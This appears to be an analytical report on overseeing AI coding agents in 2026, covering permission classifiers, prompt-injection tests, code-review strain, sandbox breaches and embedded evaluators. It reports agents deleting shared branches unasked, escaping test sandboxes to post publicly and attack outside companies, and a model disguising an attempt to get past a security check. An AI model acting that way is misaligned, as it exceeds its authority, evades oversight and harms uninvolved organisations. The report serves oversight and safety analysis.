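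Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the software's, they would have stopped about 16:

116 × 0.136 ≈ 16

Adding a tester to the software would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that fooled the software were probably also harder for people to recognise.

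An earlier test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Suppose an agent proposes 4,000 commands a month that need checking, and four are dangerous. A user who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would let three or four through each month. Auto mode, with a 17% miss rate, would let through about one every six weeks and would wrongly block about 16 harmless commands a month. The user would have far fewer decisions to make and could give each one more thought.

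Anthropic also compared real sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own setting and another AI model graded the harm.

A third test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. By the rule of three, the success rate of such attacks is below about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but only below about 4% if the ten repeats of each scenario were practically the same test. The newest Claude models also resisted nearly all the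 attacks with every permission check turned off, so the result shows little about how much protection auto mode added.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If its check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent automatically returns to the earlier stage of asking the user for permission.

### A deletion nobody had asked for

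Anthropic keeps a log of harmful things its agents have done inside the company. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a program that let several people work on it at once. The agent deleted all the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The log also includes an attempt to restructure a live database.

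Auto mode now has a sign-off rule for such cases. Anything the agent decides to do by itself counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it, and a vague request to clean up doesn't authorise a mass deletion. The rule is stricter for sending code or passwords outside the company. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic says the check later stopped Claude from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The check also misses some dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had signed off on it, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

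For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. People in an experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but someone who gets one question a week, about a system they know and would have to repair, has more reason to read it than a tester on their fiftieth prompt. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. A company that relies on human sign-off should therefore keep such requests rare and occasionally include a deliberate error as a test.

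### More code than people can review

Programmers also check an agent's work later, before it joins the shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, using AI.

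The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

The human reviews also became thinner. Here are the approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start:

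| Pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The reviewers together commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed had grown ninefold.

The shortage of reviewers affected everyone's code, and reviewers weren't simply more trusting of AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

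The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the automated reviewers may have caught much of what people would have caught.

However, the merge rate can't show whether review still worked, because a reviewer who approves everything also keeps it high. The reversal rate counts only changes that someone found a problem with and decided to undo rather than repair. Neither figure includes security holes that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain in two years, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems. With three times as many changes, even a constant share of bad ones means three times as many bad changes.

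Human review is under similar strain in open-source projects, whose code is public. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests reviewed by humans stayed at about 80% for those without detectable AI use, but fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% for those from people who ran fleets of agents. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the general gap in review rates between AI and other pull requests, which suggests the most prolific contributors account for much of it.

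### Tests that reached real organisations

Developers test agents in simulated environments before giving them real work. A trainee in an airline simulator cannot affect a real aircraft, but an agent's test environment consists of real computers running real commands, and only barriers keep the effects inside. Those barriers failed several times in 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild case. The company asked an internal model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on the company's Slack, a messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions said to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking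 entries used it.

Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI could not take the information back. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier, so their clean record was not evidence that the barrier would hold against a more persistent model.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three companies' systems during similar tests, and disclosed another case in September, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Anadolu news agency reported that the tests behind the first three breaches had been misconfigured. California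 has since sued OpenAI, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, but no court has yet tested that claim.

Simulation is a safe stage only if someone checks that the simulated environment is isolated from live systems. Otherwise an agent can act on real systems during a test without any observer knowing, and put people at risk who never agreed to take part. Before each test, and whenever the model or the network changes, a developer could have a separate team try to reach a harmless outside target from inside the environment. Someone outside the test could also watch for unexpected connections and have the authority to cut them off. These checks take time, but that is a much smaller burden than an attack on another company.

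### Permission withdrawn and restored

The model that posted on GitHub had been built by OpenAI to work alone for very long periods. A few people inside the company were using it under monitoring when it began to do things that earlier tests hadn't revealed. In one case, a security check blocked its attempt to get at other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model then disguised the attempt to get past the check. Its comments to the user openly described what it was doing.

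This shows a weakness in case-by-case approval that more attention wouldn't fix, because each step can look acceptable on its own even when the whole sequence leads to something the user would never approve. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the entire sequence and can halt a session until the user reviews it. It also wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks.

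OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it could on one machine and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

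This is how staged authorisation should work. Limited use revealed a fault, and OpenAI withdrew permission and tested the repair before restoring access. The evidence for the repair is modest, though, because replaying known failures doesn't show whether the safeguards catch new ones, and OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions the clean weeks included. The company also decided for itself when the model was ready to return.

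In August OpenAI paused more of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the pause included OpenAI's largest training run. OpenAI then assessed each workload before letting it resume, with stronger isolation, tighter limits on network access and continuous security testing. A significant number stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer environments.

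Checking each workload separately takes longer than lifting the pause all at once, but it lets safe work continue and gives the teams responsible for the rest a reason to fix their environments. OpenAI prioritised moving its safety research, which is sensible because a long pause would otherwise delay the work needed to end it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

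Someone inside an AI company can learn how often a model misbehaved during training or whether staff ignored a warning, which an outside evaluator who sees only the finished model can't. They could also compare what the company publishes about an incident with its internal records, which matters when nearly all the evidence about agents comes from their makers.

By 15 October, six METR employees had office space and computers at Anthropic and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly disagree with the redactions. Evaluators at two lower levels get less information, and those at the lowest level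 need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training. The other two groups have fixed terms:

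| Group | Time at OpenAI | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own safety controls |
| Transluce | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

These terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed questions, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI may withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell the public about these limits, so readers can at least judge how much it could see.

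The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, since the evaluators leave after six weeks and OpenAI chooses whom they speak to, neither of which is normally true of employees. Even Anthropic's arrangement involves only six people. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that they can't audit a whole laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. They could still learn a lot from a random sample of incidents if they draw the sample themselves.

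Both companies choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who is too critical may not be invited back, a problem that also affects surgical proctors. Anthropic says its evaluators must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This removes the most direct pressure to be lenient, but organisations that study AI also value access, which they could lose.

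None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Evaluators can report a danger but not intervene, so they are not observers in the sense used here. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, and METR has no such authority behind it.

Giving evaluators a general veto has drawbacks. Six newcomers could misjudge a complicated system, and a company might share less with people who could halt its work. Evaluators can also put some pressure on a company by publishing a report, particularly when lawmakers and courts are paying attention. But a report that appears weeks later can't stop an agent while it is breaking into another company. Stopping it has to be the job of automatic monitors and staff who can cut the connection at once.

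A government could provide the missing authority. According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. If the law also required them to report serious dangers directly to that agency, the agency as well as the company could act on their findings, and the evaluators would not need their own veto.
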